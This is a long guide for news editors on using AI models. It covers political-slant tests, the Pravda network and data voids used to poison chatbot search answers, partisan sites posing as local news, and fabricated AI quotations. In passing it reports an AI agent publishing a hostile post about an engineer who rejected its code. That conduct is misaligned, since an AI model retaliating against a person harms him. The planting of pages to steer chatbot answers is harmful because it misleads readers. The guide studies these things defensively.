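Independent tests find much more slant than developers' own tests, which find little. Anthropic gave six models 1,350 pairs of requests from opposing political sides, such as requests to defend each party's healthcare policy. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then judged whether the two answers in each pair were equally helpful and detailed. Phan and colleagues also used matched requests, but their main measure, sentiment consistency, compares the rhetoric of the two answers. A judge based on GPT-5.5 checked each pair for 38 techniques, such as adding caveats to only one side. Higher scores are better on both tests.

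| Developer | Even-handedness (Anthropic, November 2025) | Sentiment consistency (Phan and colleagues, May 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Google | 97% (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | 40.5% (Gemini 3.1 Pro) |
| xAI | 96% (Grok 4) | 25.2% (Grok 4.3) |
| OpenAI | 89% (GPT-5) | 38.0% (GPT-5.5) |

The models probably did not become so much more biased in six months. Two answers can do well on Anthropic's test because they are equally long and helpful, even if one is full of phrases like "critics argue" and the other has none. Searching for 38 techniques also gives a judge many more chances to find a difference.

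Anthropic's own models scored 94% and 95%. The company tested them with its system prompt, which asks for political balance. It tested GPT-5 and Gemini without a system prompt, so the small differences between the top four models mean little. Human graders agreed on even-handedness only 85% of the time.

A model can get a good score for sentiment consistency by hedging every answer, so Phan and colleagues also measured helpfulness. GPT-5.5 scored 76.3% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 72.8%. They call this measure "helpfulness consistency", but it averages the scores of single answers, so a model that fully helped one side and refused the other would get the same 50% as a model that half-helped both.

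OpenAI tested its models with about 500 questions, which covered 100 topics from five political positions ranging from charged liberal to charged conservative. GPT-5's bias scores were about 30% lower than those of earlier models. OpenAI also estimated that less than 0.01% of all ChatGPT responses showed signs of political bias. But most ChatGPT responses have nothing to do with politics, so the rate among political responses could be much higher. If one in 100 responses were political, it could be as high as 1%. The test left out web search, so it doesn't cover slant in the choice of sources.

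In a study that Harrison describes, Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall showed more than 10,000 Americans answers from 24 models to 30 political questions. On 18 of the questions, both Republicans and Democrats saw nearly all the models' answers as left-leaning. Participants rated OpenAI's models as the most slanted and Google's as the least. When the researchers told models to be neutral, participants found the answers less biased and trusted them more. The models date from early 2025 or before, so the ranking of companies may have changed.

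Earlier research on generated news is now mostly of historical interest. *From Entity Mentions to Tone* (2026) mentions a study that used language models to write biased news and found that this news could affect public opinion. *How LLMs Fail to Support Fact-Checking* (2025) found that ChatGPT and Claude favoured the *Washington Post*, the *New York Times* and CNN as sources over right-leaning outlets such as Fox News. These experiments show that slant is possible, but not how often today's models produce it.

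### Fair by which standard?

Anthropic acknowledges that there is no agreed definition of political bias. Tests commonly compare a model's output with one of three baselines: equal treatment of the parties, agreement with the evidence, or readers' sense of what is fair.

Equal treatment and accuracy can conflict. Suppose one Eastmere party puts the deficit at $4 million, as the budget papers do, and the other puts it at $40 million. Giving both figures equal weight treats the parties alike but misleads readers. Calling the second figure wrong follows the evidence, but that party's supporters may think the report is biased. Hall says of his own method that an answer people perceive as neutral may be factually wrong, and a correct one may not seem neutral.

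Fulay and colleagues found a related conflict when they trained reward models on collections of true and false statements. The resulting models tended to lean left. The evidence on the disputed questions may have favoured left-leaning positions more often, or the people who assembled the collections may have chosen statements with a political tilt. The result doesn't show which explanation is right, but developers can't assume that making a model more truthful will also make it score as more balanced.

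Treating all opinions equally also has limits. Ceron and colleagues argue that complete neutrality is impossible, because it would require giving defenses of Nazism the same opportunity as other opinions. Harrison writes that a neutral tone can reinforce the status quo, which some readers would see as a slant.

It makes sense to use different baselines for different parts of a news story. Evidence should decide factual claims, such as the size of the deficit. Equal treatment of competing views suits questions of value, such as whether the library is worth a higher tax. If readers complain that a report is unfair, the editor should look at it again, but complaints alone don't prove that it is slanted.

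### A matched-prompt test

An editor can test a model for party slant by giving it the same story twice with the parties swapped. Suppose the Eastmere newsroom wants a model to draft council reports. In the example below, A and B stand for two real parties, because a model has no associations with invented names.

1. **Write one set of facts.** Party A proposed a budget with a 3% tax rise to close a $4 million deficit. Party B opposed it, and the council rejected it by eight votes to four. The editor adds two quotations from each party, of similar length and force.
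2. **Swap the parties.** In the second version, Party B proposes the budget and Party A opposes it. The editor changes the party names everywhere and leaves everything else alone. Neither prompt mentions the newsroom's politics or its readers' opinions.
3. **Repeat each prompt.** The editor asks for a 200-word report 20 times per version, each time in a new chat with any memory feature switched off. A single pair could differ by chance.
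4. **Hide the parties.** A colleague replaces the names with "the proposing party" and "the opposing party" and shuffles the 40 reports.
5. **Count.** Two people who don't know which version each report came from record loaded labels, missing facts, quotations and endings. They settle disagreements before anyone reveals the names.

People should do the counting, because models can add their own slant. In an experiment described in *From Entity Mentions to Tone*, models judged the tone of identical phrases differently when the politician's name changed. Using fictitious names reduced the effect. Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues (2026) found in *Political Alignment in Large Language Models* that models often labelled neutral articles as left-leaning. The models correctly identified 19.2% of far-left content but only 2.0% of far-right content.

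The invented results are as follows.

| Count in 20 reports | Party A proposes | Party B proposes |
|---|---|---|
| Reports that call the tax rise a "hike", "raid" or "grab" | 13 | 4 |
| Reports that omit the deficit | 9 | 3 |
| Quotations from the proposing party | 21 | 34 |
| Quotations from the opposing party | 38 | 36 |
| Reports that end with criticism of the budget | 16 | 15 |

The model used loaded labels for the same tax rise in 13 reports when Party A proposed it and in 4 when Party B did. If the party's name made no difference, a gap at least this large would occur in about one test in 100. The gap in omissions is weaker evidence, since chance would produce one at least that large in about one test in 12. The more features the coders count, the more likely one is to differ by chance, so the editor should confirm any surprising gap with a new set of reports.

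The quotation counts lean in the same direction. Party A got 21 quotations when it proposed the budget, while Party B got 34 when it did. The parties got almost the same number when they opposed the budget.

Of the 40 reports, 31 ended with criticism of the budget, whichever party had proposed it, so the pattern isn't party slant. It could be a slant against tax rises, which swapping the parties can't detect, or a habit of giving the winning side the last word. Running the test again with the council approving the budget would help the editor tell which.

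To fix the problems the test found, the editor can tell the model to write "tax rise", state the deficit and quote each party twice. The editor can then repeat the test. Milder words may not be enough. *Can AI Debias the News?* (2026) found that rewriting partisan news made it more acceptable to the other side only when the rewrite dealt with its ideological framing. Models also overestimated how well their own rewrites worked, so people should judge the new reports too.

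The same method works for countries if the facts are plausible for both. If Norway jails a newspaper editor in the prompt, the model may write a different story because the event would be surprising there, and that difference isn't evidence of bias. An editor comparing languages should translate all the reports into one language before the coders start counting, so that they can't tell which language each report was written in.

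## Handling propaganda and partisan sites among the sources

A model that treats two parties evenly can still pass on one party's message if its web search returns pages that promote that party. In October 2026, less than two weeks before the US midterm elections, NPR asked ChatGPT which House candidates in a Michigan district cared about affordability. ChatGPT put the Democrat Sean McCann first and cited the Kalamazoo Beacon (Huo, 2026, *Websites pretending to be local news are boosting Democratic candidates*). The Beacon presents itself as a local news outlet, but all 16 of its stories were about McCann. The answer may well have been accurate, but a reader couldn't tell that it came from what NPR called a thinly veiled political ad.

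### How planted pages reach an answer

Retrieval favours pages that match the question, but a close match is no evidence that a page is true. Search engines also rank pages partly by signs of quality, and some developers block sites they distrust. On a well-covered subject, relying on close matches does little harm because reliable reports match the question too.

The danger is greater in a data void, a topic with so few reliable pages that unreliable ones dominate the search results. Invented events create data voids automatically. Suppose six websites falsely report that the mayor of Eastmere has secretly sold the town library to a developer. No newspaper has written about a sale, because there wasn't one. A search for "Eastmere library sold" will find the six false reports, which match the query better than any accurate article about the library.

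*AI and Data Voids*, by NewsGuard editor Sadeghi (2025), gives an example from January 2025, when Russian state media claimed that a Danish F-16 instructor named Jepp Hansen had died in a strike on the Ukrainian city of Kryvyi Rih. Until then, searches for the name had found only an obscure Danish immigrant to 19th-century America. Denmark's military said it had no such instructor, but chatbots from You.com and Meta repeated the story as fact.

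Honest people also fill gaps in the information available to chatbots. The New York Times' *US politicians are trying to change what chatbots say about them* (2026) describes Dustin Lloyd, a candidate for Missouri's legislature about whom chatbots had only basic information. He published a question-and-answer page about himself on his campaign site, and the chatbots began to use it. A chatbot may also repeat an accusation against a candidate if the only detailed page available contains one.

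Reliable sources on breaking news are often scarce for the first day or so. On 20 October 2026, a video that was probably AI-generated falsely accused James Talarico, the Democratic Senate candidate in Texas, of misconduct. Researchers linked it to Storm-1516, a Russian influence operation. Almost 24 hours later, Google's Gemini and AI Overview and Microsoft's Copilot were repeating the false claim, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility*. The pages AI Overview cited didn't mention the matter.

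A chatbot can warn users when it finds little or nothing on a topic, but it may not recognise when someone has deliberately filled that data void. *Data-Void Exploits in Web-Searching LLMs* (2026) describes an experiment that planted harmless invented claims. Before planting them, the researchers checked that models searched for each topic and reported finding little or nothing. Once planted pages exist, the search returns results and the warning may disappear.

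### The dispute over the Pravda network

The best-known case is the Pravda network, about 150 websites that republish material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers in dozens of languages. By one estimate it published 3.6 million articles in 2024, yet one of its English-language sites had only 955 visitors a month. NewsGuard argued in *A well-funded Moscow-based global ‘news’ network has infected Western artificial intelligence tools* (March 2025) that the network's real audience was search engines and AI systems. Researchers call this tactic "LLM grooming".

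In *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) challenged the warning. In their own test in April 2025, they put 13 prompts to four chatbots eight times each.

| | NewsGuard | Alyukov and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Answers | 450, from ten chatbots | 416, from four chatbots |
| Repeated the false claim | 33.6% | 5% |
| Linked to a Pravda site | 12.4% | 8% |

The two tests found that chatbots linked to the network at fairly similar rates, so most of the disagreement is about how often chatbots repeated its claims. Part of the gap arises because a third of NewsGuard's prompts simulated people who wanted to produce propaganda, and some included instructions for getting round a chatbot's safeguards. The grading also differed, because NewsGuard counted an answer as misinformation if it repeated the claim with only a caveat urging caution, while Alyukov and colleagues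 counted only answers that confirmed the claim.

Alyukov and colleagues also criticised NewsGuard for not publishing its full set of prompts. In its *Frequently Asked Questions About Our Methodology*, NewsGuard calls the hostile prompts "a feature, not a bug", because some people do use chatbots that way, and offers prompts to researchers on request. NewsGuard also says later tests often get better answers because rebuttals have appeared in the meantime. Such rebuttals could have improved the chatbots' answers in April, when Alyukov and colleagues reused five of NewsGuard's prompts more than six weeks after its report.

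Their strongest evidence is that links to Pravda appeared only in answers to prompts they considered highly specific. Of the 34 answers with links to the network, 20 came from prompts about obscure claims found only in Pravda stories and 14 from NewsGuard's prompts. None of the 96 answers about widely debunked claims linked to it. If grooming had worked, they argue, the links would have appeared across all kinds of prompts.

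This is good evidence that voids matter, but it doesn't rule out the network's influence. A flood of articles might influence chatbots only where nothing reliable competes with it. Alyukov and colleagues doubt that Pravda targets voids, because it translates pro-Kremlin material in bulk whether or not Western media have covered the subject. But a network that republishes in bulk will fill some voids even if it doesn't target them.

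The two sides disagree less than their headlines suggest. NewsGuard's co-chief executive, Crovitz, also blames data voids in his commentary *‘Data Voids’ Cause AI Models to Spread Russian Disinformation*. The remaining dispute is mostly about how often ordinary users encounter these claims and whether Russia aims them at chatbots. UNITED24 Media's *Russia infiltrates AI and search engines with massive fabricated news network*, relaying a Bloomberg report, describes leaked plans for fictitious think tanks that would publish pro-Kremlin content. These plans are evidence of intent, but they don't show that the tactic works. Links in an answer don't show that anyone has altered a model's training either, because they come from a web search. There is separate evidence that Chinese state media affects models through their training text.

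An average across products can also hide one product's poor results. Copilot gave 104 of the 416 answers in the April test, but nearly all the Pravda links came from it. Close to a third of its answers contained one. Gemini confirmed false claims most often, in 13.5% of its answers.

Blocking the Pravda network's sites would not have stopped most of the errors. Of the 21 answers that confirmed a false claim, only four used a Pravda link to support it. Sadeghi similarly reports that in NewsGuard's May 2025 audit, some chatbots had stopped citing Pravda but repeated the same kinds of claims from other propaganda sites.

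### Chatbots compared with search engines

Search engines return planted pages too, so an editor who uses one instead of a chatbot may still encounter them. For the experiment that NPR published in August 2026, NewsGuard supplied 15 false narratives spread by Russia, China and Iran or their allies. The researchers wrote two questions about each, one neutral ("Did this happen?") and one that assumed the story was true ("Why did this happen?"). In mid-July they put the 30 questions to six chatbots with web access and four search engines.

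NPR checked three things in each AI answer:

1. Did it begin with an accurate yes or no, or by challenging the false premise?
2. Did it accurately analyse the premise or the sourcing at any point?
3. Did it reach the right conclusion?

An answer counted as a debunk if it passed all three checks, as a complete failure if it failed all three, and as muddled otherwise. Chatbots debunked the narratives about three-quarters of the time.

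To compare chatbots with search engines, NPR counted a response as a failure only if it did not challenge the falsehood at all. A page of search results failed if its only relevant links repeated the false story uncritically. Chatbots failed less often, although the test was lenient on search engines, which passed with one sound link anywhere on the first page, even if few people would have clicked on it.

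The AI summaries that appear above search results failed more often than the links below them. Google's summaries debunked most of the narratives, Bing's failed to debunk most of them, and DuckDuckGo's fell in between. Bing produced a summary for fewer than half of the questions, so its result is based on at most 14 summaries.

Google objected that many of the "failed" answers contained useful context and links, but NPR found that answers mixing a false story with helpful information came mainly from chatbots rather than search summaries. Google also objected that people rarely ask such questions. That is a fair objection to treating the figures as error rates for ordinary searches, but it matters less to an editor checking a suspicious story, who asks exactly this kind of question.

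One of those mixed answers shows why NPR didn't count them as debunks. When asked whether thousands of Ukrainian soldiers treated in French hospitals had stayed in the country illegally, Meta AI attributed the claim to the magazine *Le Point*. The claim actually came from a video impersonating the magazine, which had never reported it. Meta AI said it could find no official confirmation, but only in the sixth paragraph.

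### The same claims in Mandarin and English

Chatbots do worse where reliable reporting is scarcer. Lin and Blachez (2026) compared languages for NewsGuard in *Chinese State-Sponsored Content Dominates the Mandarin Media Ecosystem*, testing 11 chatbots on ten pro-China false claims, half about Taiwan and half about the West. The table gives the share of answers that repeated the claim when the prompt was neutral or assumed the claim was true.

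| Subject of the claim | English | Mandarin |
|---|---|---|
| The West | 15% | 25% |
| Taiwan | 33% | 38% |
| All ten claims | 24% | 33% |

(The two Mandarin rates average 31.5%, so at least one of the published figures must be slightly off.)

One of the claims was that millions of people in Taiwan had signed a petition to impeach President Lai Ching-te. The French company Mistral's chatbot found no credible evidence of the petition when asked in English, but in Mandarin it confirmed the story and cited Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency. Mistral told NewsGuard that its chatbot relies on vetted websites and blocks untrustworthy ones.

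The subject made more difference than the language. The rate in English was 18 points higher for Taiwan than for the West, while the rate for Western subjects was 10 points higher in Mandarin than in English. Lin and Blachez suggest that foreign outlets report little of Taiwan's local news, so Chinese state media supply much of the material. If so, an editor who asks about Taiwan only in English is still exposed to Chinese state media.

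With ten claims, the test is too small to compare individual chatbots. Meta AI's rates of 10% in English and 25% in Mandarin come from two and five answers out of 20. ChatGPT, Gemini and Inflection's Pi did worse in English. Two of the versions NewsGuard lists as tested, Grok-2 and Gemini 2.0, were old by July 2026.

### Partisan sites that resemble local news

War propaganda often contains a false claim that someone can refute, but partisan election coverage may contain none. In September 2026, NewsGuard's analysts published an audit in *Politico* of sites that look like local newspapers but belong to political networks. According to Novaknown's *Election Chatbots Cited Partisan News Sites* (2026), 48.2% of 168 answers from seven chatbots cited at least one such site, and only one answer identified a cited site as partisan.

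ChatGPT cited these sites in 17 of its 24 answers and Grok in seven. NewsGuard chose the 12 sites that the prompts involved, so the 48.2% doesn't show how often voters would see such sites when asking their own questions. The failure to disclose is more worrying, because it occurred in nearly every answer that cited one of the sites.

Left-leaning sites appeared in 36.3% of answers and right-leaning ones in 11.9%. NewsGuard noted that the progressive networks had published much more often during the period. A chatbot with no political bias could still produce lopsided answers because more material from one side was available.

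Other tests that autumn showed similar problems. When NPR asked about competitive House races, ChatGPT cited the network that includes the Kalamazoo Beacon in 19 answers, about half the total, according to Bot Mutiny's *ChatGPT Cited Sites Posing as Local News, NPR Finds* (2026). Huo reports that Google's products avoided promoting those sites. The *Washington Post* tested how often chatbots cited the Ballot Brief, an election guide that one man had built with AI. ChatGPT cited it in 22% of answers and Copilot in 75%, according to Werdmuller's *Chatbot election answers are dominated by one right-wing dude* (2026).

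These results are consistent with chatbots' good performance in NPR's experiment on foreign propaganda. A chatbot can refute a famous falsehood by finding someone else's rebuttal. It is less likely to find one for an obscure claim, a claim in a language with little independent reporting, or a video posted yesterday. An accurate but one-sided article about a candidate's housing plan may never be rebutted, so a chatbot's skill at debunking doesn't protect readers from the article's slant.

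### What helps

Published fact-checks help most directly, because they add reliable information where there is little. Morgan Wack, a researcher at the University of Zurich, told NPR that AI tools give inaccurate information more often when there are many questionable sources and few reliable ones. He and other researchers found that fact-checks may greatly improve a model's answers once they enter its training data.

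NewsGuard's *Two Data Filters Appear Able to Protect LLMs from Russian ‘Infection’* (2025) describes a test using 30 prompts about Russian false claims. Ten leading chatbots repeated the claims 20% of the time, while a model supplied with NewsGuard's source ratings and fact-checks never did. NewsGuard sells both products, and its database of rebuttals covers claims like the ones in the test. The result suggests that a model will use a rebuttal it is given, but doesn't show that it would recognise a new false claim.

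An editor can search for the claim with "fact check", in several languages if the story is foreign. Mike Caulfield, a digital literacy expert at the University of Washington, told NPR that a chatbot had once found him the only existing rebuttal of a conspiracy theory, and the rebuttal was in Turkish. If none exists and the rumour is already spreading locally, the newsroom can publish one that uses the words people are searching for. For the library story, "Eastmere library has not been sold, land registry shows" would give search engines and chatbots something accurate to find. It may be better to ignore a rumour that hardly anyone has heard, since a rebuttal would also spread it.

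It helps to know who owns a partisan site, because a trustworthy-sounding name proves nothing. Novaknown mentions three Alaskan outlets with similar names. American Independent Media is behind the Alaska Independent, and One Nation, a group aligned with the Republicans, is behind the Alaska Navigator. The Juneau Independent, which reported on both, has no connection with the Alaska Independent.

An editor can look for named staff, a funding statement and the site's registration date, then read its other stories. A few minutes on the Kalamazoo Beacon would have shown that it covered only one candidate. If the owner has a stake in the story, the newsroom should name the owner as well as the site. NPR couldn't find out who ran the Beacon, and in a case like that it is better to drop the site and take the candidate's position from his own published plan.

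Caulfield also recommends giving the chatbot a "second whack" at the question by asking it to look at the evidence and sources and summarise them. He says the second answer is usually better, though he bases this on his experience, not on the NPR experiment. For the library rumour, the editor could ask who owns each of the six sites, what evidence each one offers and whether the council has denied the sale.

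The chatbot may still leave out something important. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* describes chatbots that used Pravda articles without mentioning the network's links to Russia, even though their source lists included reports proving those links. So the editor has to open the sources as well as read the second answer. If six sites carry the same story and none cites a document or a named witness, the next step is to phone the mayor and check the land registry.

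## Choosing which newsroom tasks to give a model

A model saves a newsroom time mainly on tasks where the editor already has the material that would expose an error. If editors had to open every source and phone the mayor to check each generated sentence, they would save little time. A reporter with a recording of a council meeting can check a quotation in a minute. If the same reporter asks a model for the history of Eastmere's library from memory, the reporter has to research every date in the answer.

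So the first question about any task is whether the editor has a source to check the output against. The table sorts common tasks roughly from easiest to hardest to check.

| Task | What to check against | Typical error | Main cost of checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcription | The recording | A misheard name or number, or words nobody spoke | Replaying each passage used |
| Translation | The original text | A lost negative or a softened accusation | The time of someone who reads both languages |
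| Summary | The document | A claim the document doesn't contain | Reading the document |
| Headline or alert | The article | A claim stronger than the article's | Seconds, if an editor sees it before readers do |
| Archive search | The articles found | A relevant article that the search missed | Searching again another way |
| Drafting from memory | Nothing, until someone finds sources | Invented details | Finding a source for every claim |
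| Judging what is news | Nothing | A good story that nobody pursues | Reading what the model rejected |

### Transcripts and quotations

A reporter might spend four hours typing up an hour-long interview. If a model produces the transcript and the reporter uses five quotations, checking them against the recording takes perhaps ten minutes. Accuracy varies with the recording, the accents and the language, so a newsroom should try a tool on its own audio first. An editor can also check a translation against the source, but one who can't read the source needs a colleague who can.

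A source helps only if someone opens it. In February 2026, the technology site Ars Technica ran an article containing fabricated quotes. The article was about Scott Shambaugh, an engineer who had rejected code from an AI agent, which then published a hostile post about him. The reporter later said that he had been ill and had tried to use an experimental AI tool to extract verbatim source material, according to Briefly's *Ars Technica Fires Reporter After AI Controversy Involving Fabricated Quotes*. The OECD's *Ars Technica Fires Reporter After AI-Generated Fabricated Quotes Published* (2026) identifies the tools as ChatGPT and one based on Claude Code.

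Shambaugh noticed that the article attributed sentences to his blog that he had never written. Ars Technica's *Editor's Note* (2026) confirmed that an AI tool had fabricated the quotations and called their publication "a serious failure of our standards". The site retracted the article and dismissed the reporter. In April it published its AI policy for readers, which requires quotations to come from interviews or documents the reporter has reviewed, according to Feedbagel's *Ars Technica's Newsroom AI Policy*.

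Pulling quotations from a document is a reasonable job for a model. The blog post was public, and searching it for each quotation would have taken a minute or two.

*The New York Times* published a similar error two months later. On 14 April, its Canada bureau chief quoted Pierre Poilievre, the Conservative leader, calling politicians who had changed parties "turncoats". A reader looked for the remark in Poilievre's March speeches, couldn't find it, and asked the next day where it came from, according to Unpublished's *The New York Times Got Caught Using AI Hallucinations in Its Reporting*. The correction appeared on 1 May. According to the newspaper's note, reproduced in Willison (2026), an AI tool had summarised Poilievre's views and presented the summary as a quotation, and the reporter should have checked it. The *Times* later reminded freelancers of its AI rules, according to Pugliese's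 *NYT just sent a memo to all freelancers on use of A.I*, although a staff member had made this mistake.

Until the reporter checks the speech itself, asking a model what a politician said is closer to drafting from memory than to transcription, even though the answer may look like a transcript because it is in quotation marks.

Extensive editing can miss false quotations. *I wrote The Future of Truth and then found to my alarm* (Rosenbaum, 2026) describes a book that went through five editorial rounds and more than 4,000 tracked changes. Its author later discovered 26 quotations in it that didn't hold up. Editors can rework the sentences around a quotation many times without anyone looking up the original.

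### Summaries

Summarising has the best-measured error rates of any task in the table. Vectara, a company that sells software for detecting and correcting unsupported claims, gives models more than 7,700 articles to summarise, on subjects including politics, law, medicine and sport. It instructs each model to use only the article and not to infer anything. A second program scores each summary from 0 to 1 for consistency with the article, and a summary that scores below 0.5 counts as a hallucination.

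In late 2025, Google's small Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite had the lowest rate, at 3.3%. The company's much more capable Gemini 3 Pro was at 13.6%, and GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4 were all above 10%. All of these models now have successors, but the order still suggests that the best model for hard questions may not be the best for summaries. Part of the gap may come from models adding true background from memory, which breaks the test's rules without misleading anyone.

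The rates were higher for long and complex articles, so a budget paper is riskier to summarise than a press release. A program did the grading, so its mistakes also affect the figures. Vectara has another grader, FaithJudge, which shows a language model examples of errors that people have marked and asks it to judge new output. *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* explains that this test also covers answering questions and turning data into text. For 12 models, mostly from 2024 and 2025, the *EMNLP 2025 FaithJudge Poster* (2025) lists rates from 6% to 21%.

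A low error rate can still produce frequent errors. If 5% of summaries contain an unsupported claim and the errors are independent, a daily digest of ten summaries will contain at least one such claim on about 40% of days. If the rate is 10%, that rises to about 65% of days.

Outside news, *Faithful by Design* (Williams, 2026) tested how well three models summarized 200 clinical trials for doctors, patients and insurers. Unsupported claims were the main failure for all three. Connecting a model to a database of medical research raised the average faithfulness score by only 0.013, so giving a model more reference material doesn't replace comparing its summary with the document it summarizes.

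For that comparison, the editor can find additions by looking for each of the summary's claims in the document, which may take five minutes for a 150-word summary, but has to read the whole document to find omissions. A summary therefore saves the most time when it helps a reporter decide whether a document is worth reading, and the least when the newsroom is going to publish it.

*The Daily Beast* experimented with publishing AI-written news summaries of about 150 words, which it calls "cheats". Arana (2026) reports in *The Daily Beast's AI Could Crack Jokes. It Couldn't Check Facts* that an error got through despite the site's safeguards.

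### Headlines, alerts and captions

A headline is a very short summary, so losing one word can reverse its meaning. If the Eastmere council postpones the library's closure, "Council saves library" is wrong, and a reader who sees only the headline can't tell. But an editor who has just read the article can reject a bad headline in seconds, and if a model offers five options, one may well be better than the editor's own.

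Apple's notification summaries reached readers without an editor checking them. In December 2024, an iPhone feature condensed several BBC News alerts into one, which included the false claim that the man accused of killing the chief executive of UnitedHealthcare had shot himself. The BBC complained because the alert appeared under its name. Apple first promised clearer labelling and then, in January 2025, suspended the summaries for news and entertainment apps. The BBC's own alerts were accurate, but the phone rewrote them after they had left the newsroom.

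Captions need more care than headlines because the model has to interpret the picture as well as write the words. In a test by Google, models scored below 50% on the image tasks. Hacks/Hackers' *Google's New Benchmark Reveals Wide Gaps in AI Factual Accuracy* recommends that a person review every generated image description, and warns that newsroom work involves messier material and more time pressure than such tests.

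### Searching an archive

Some publishers limit a model to articles they have already edited. When Consumer Reports introduced a test version of its chatbot, AskCR, all its language-model tools either summarised its own published work or used that work to answer questions. Tani (2026) reports in *New York Times tests out AI-generated search summaries* that *The New York Times* has tried an AI-powered search page on a small share of its visitors.

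This arrangement gives the reader an article to check each answer against. It should also work well, because Suzgun and colleagues found that chatbots nearly always extract the right answer once they have the right page. But the search can still miss an article. A reporter who asks whether the Eastmere council has rejected a budget before, and gets "no earlier case found", should search the archive by hand before writing that this is the first time. An old article can also mislead if it has gone out of date.

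### Drafting articles

Automated articles are older than chatbots. The Associated Press had published them for nearly a decade by 2023, according to CBS News' *CNET's decision to write stories with AI backfires*. Traditional systems put figures from a database into sentences that people wrote in advance, so they can repeat a wrong figure but can't make one up.

A language model can do similar work if the editor supplies all the facts. Given the official minutes, it can draft 200 words on the Eastmere vote, and the editor can compare each sentence with the minutes. If the editor then asks for two paragraphs of background, the model draws on memory, and those paragraphs need far more checking than the rest of the draft.

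A series of articles written with a model's help can need a lot of checking. The technology site CNET used what it called an "internally designed AI engine" to help write 77 basic explainers about personal finance. One implied that $10,000 in a savings account at 3% interest would earn $10,300 in a year, but the trade publication B&T pointed out that the true figure is $300. After the news site Futurism reported on the articles and the error in January 2023, CNET audited the whole series.

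CNET corrected 41 of the 77 articles, or 53%, according to Engadget's *CNET had to correct most of its AI-written articles*. A few needed substantial corrections, and the rest had smaller faults such as transposed numbers, incomplete company names and vague wording. CNET also edited some articles for plagiarism. The Decoder's *CNET sets new guardrails for AI-generated content* (2023) reports that CNET paused the tool and promised more transparency and better plagiarism checks.

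CNET had said that an editor who knew the subject would review and fact-check every article before publication, so either those reviews missed the errors or they didn't happen as described. The audit covered only the AI-written articles, and a similarly strict audit of human-written explainers would have found some faults too. But compound interest follows a formula that an editor can check with a calculator, and CNET still published the wrong figure.

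In May 2025 the *Chicago Sun-Times* and the *Philadelphia Inquirer* carried a summer supplement with a list of 15 recommended books, ten of which didn't exist. The invented titles were credited to real novelists such as Isabel Allende and Andy Weir. A freelancer had used AI to compile the list for King Features, a company that sells ready-made content to newspapers. After readers noticed, the *Sun-Times* removed the supplement from its digital edition and said its newsroom had neither created nor approved it. King Features stopped working with the freelancer.

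Looking up 15 titles in a library catalogue takes about ten minutes. The freelancer, the syndicate and the newspapers could each have done it, and each may have assumed that someone else had.

A reporter who publishes too many stories also can't check them all. *Quartz website mainly produced by one AI-assisted reporter* (Waugh, 2026) describes a writer who was producing most of the business site Quartz, at more than 50 stories a day, and who appeared to be using AI heavily. In an eight-hour day, that leaves less than ten minutes to choose a subject, write the story and check it.

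### How much published news is generated

For *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025), Russell, Karpinska and colleagues collected 186,507 articles that 1,528 American newspapers published online between June and September 2025. They ran each article through Pangram, a commercial detector that is itself a language model. Pangram divides an article into segments, gives each segment a probability of being AI-generated, and then labels the whole article human-written, mixed or AI-generated.

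It labelled 5.2% of the articles AI-generated and 3.9% mixed, or about 9% in all. A mixed label means some segments look generated and others don't. The label can't show whether a model polished the reporter's draft or wrote half the story.

How many of those labels are false alarms? Pangram's own estimate is that it wrongly flags 0.001% of human-written news articles, and independent researchers found 0.08%. Russell and colleagues made a further check with 5,029 opinion pieces published before ChatGPT was widely available, and Pangram flagged five of them, or 0.10%. If $f$ is that false-positive rate, $g$ is the true share of generated articles and $r$ is the share flagged, then

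$$\text{share of flags that are false} = \frac{f\,(1-g)}{r}$$

With $f$ at 0.10% and $r$ at 9.1%, about 1% of the flags are false, so false alarms can't explain the overall result. The share of false flags is higher where few articles are flagged. Pangram flagged only 0.71% of ordinary news articles in *The New York Times*, *The Washington Post* and *The Wall Street Journal*, so about one in seven of those flags could be false.

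Some of the researchers work for Pangram, so the comparison with a rival detector, GPTZero, is important. In a sample of 1,000 articles, GPTZero gave the same label to 490 of the 500 that Pangram labeled "human", but to only 392 of the 500 that Pangram labeled "AI". If those proportions held across the whole collection, including mixed articles, GPTZero would also flag about 9% of it, but not always the same articles. The overall percentage is therefore more trustworthy than the label on any one article.

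In late 2026, readers ran a *Times* opinion essay through the AI detector Pangram, which estimated that more than 70% of it was generated. The writer, a psychotherapist, denied using AI for that essay or for several others that Pangram flagged (Dupré, 2026, *Did the New York Times Just Accidentally Publish an AI-Generated Article?*). Several flags on one person's work are weaker evidence than they seem, because a writing style that causes one false flag may cause one every time. An editor can treat a flag as a reason to ask questions, but not as proof.

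The share of generated text varies widely by topic, newspaper and language. Pangram flagged 27.7% of weather stories and 4.3% of stories about war and conflict. It flagged 1.7% of articles at newspapers with a print circulation above 100,000 and 9.3% at smaller ones. Half of the smaller papers had rates below 3%, so a minority of heavy users accounts for much of the total. Among articles in languages other than English, mostly Spanish, the rate was 31%. When Russell and colleagues machine-translated a sample of articles, Pangram became less likely to flag them, so translation alone probably doesn't explain that rate.

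Readers seldom learn any of this. Russell and colleagues examined 200 flagged articles from different newspapers, and only seven disclosed the use of AI.

They also checked the facts in 100 articles labelled AI-generated and 100 labelled human-written. They found at least one false or unsupported claim in 41 of the first group and five of the second. One article about a local newspaper's own history said the paper printed five days a week, when it printed two. Another contained quotations from a Board of Commissioners meeting that didn't match the transcript. The samples are small, and generated articles come more often from papers that may have few editors, so the tool may not have caused the whole difference. Still, 41% is the best available measure of how often generated articles contain false or unsupported claims when they are published under ordinary newsroom conditions.

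An editor may also be using a model without having chosen to. *AI in journalism* (Tobitt, 2026) lists cases in which contributors submitted generated work as their own. The *Mississippi Free Press* published an AI-written column by an author who didn't exist, and became suspicious only when the name on the invoice didn't match. The Australian site Crikey took down a series of articles because their writer had broken its rules by using ChatGPT for editing. The people a reporter quotes can also supply generated text. Among articles that the detector Pangram labelled human-written and that had quotations long enough to test, 3.4% contained at least one quotation that appeared to be generated, though Pangram is less reliable on short passages.

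### Choosing stories and viewpoints

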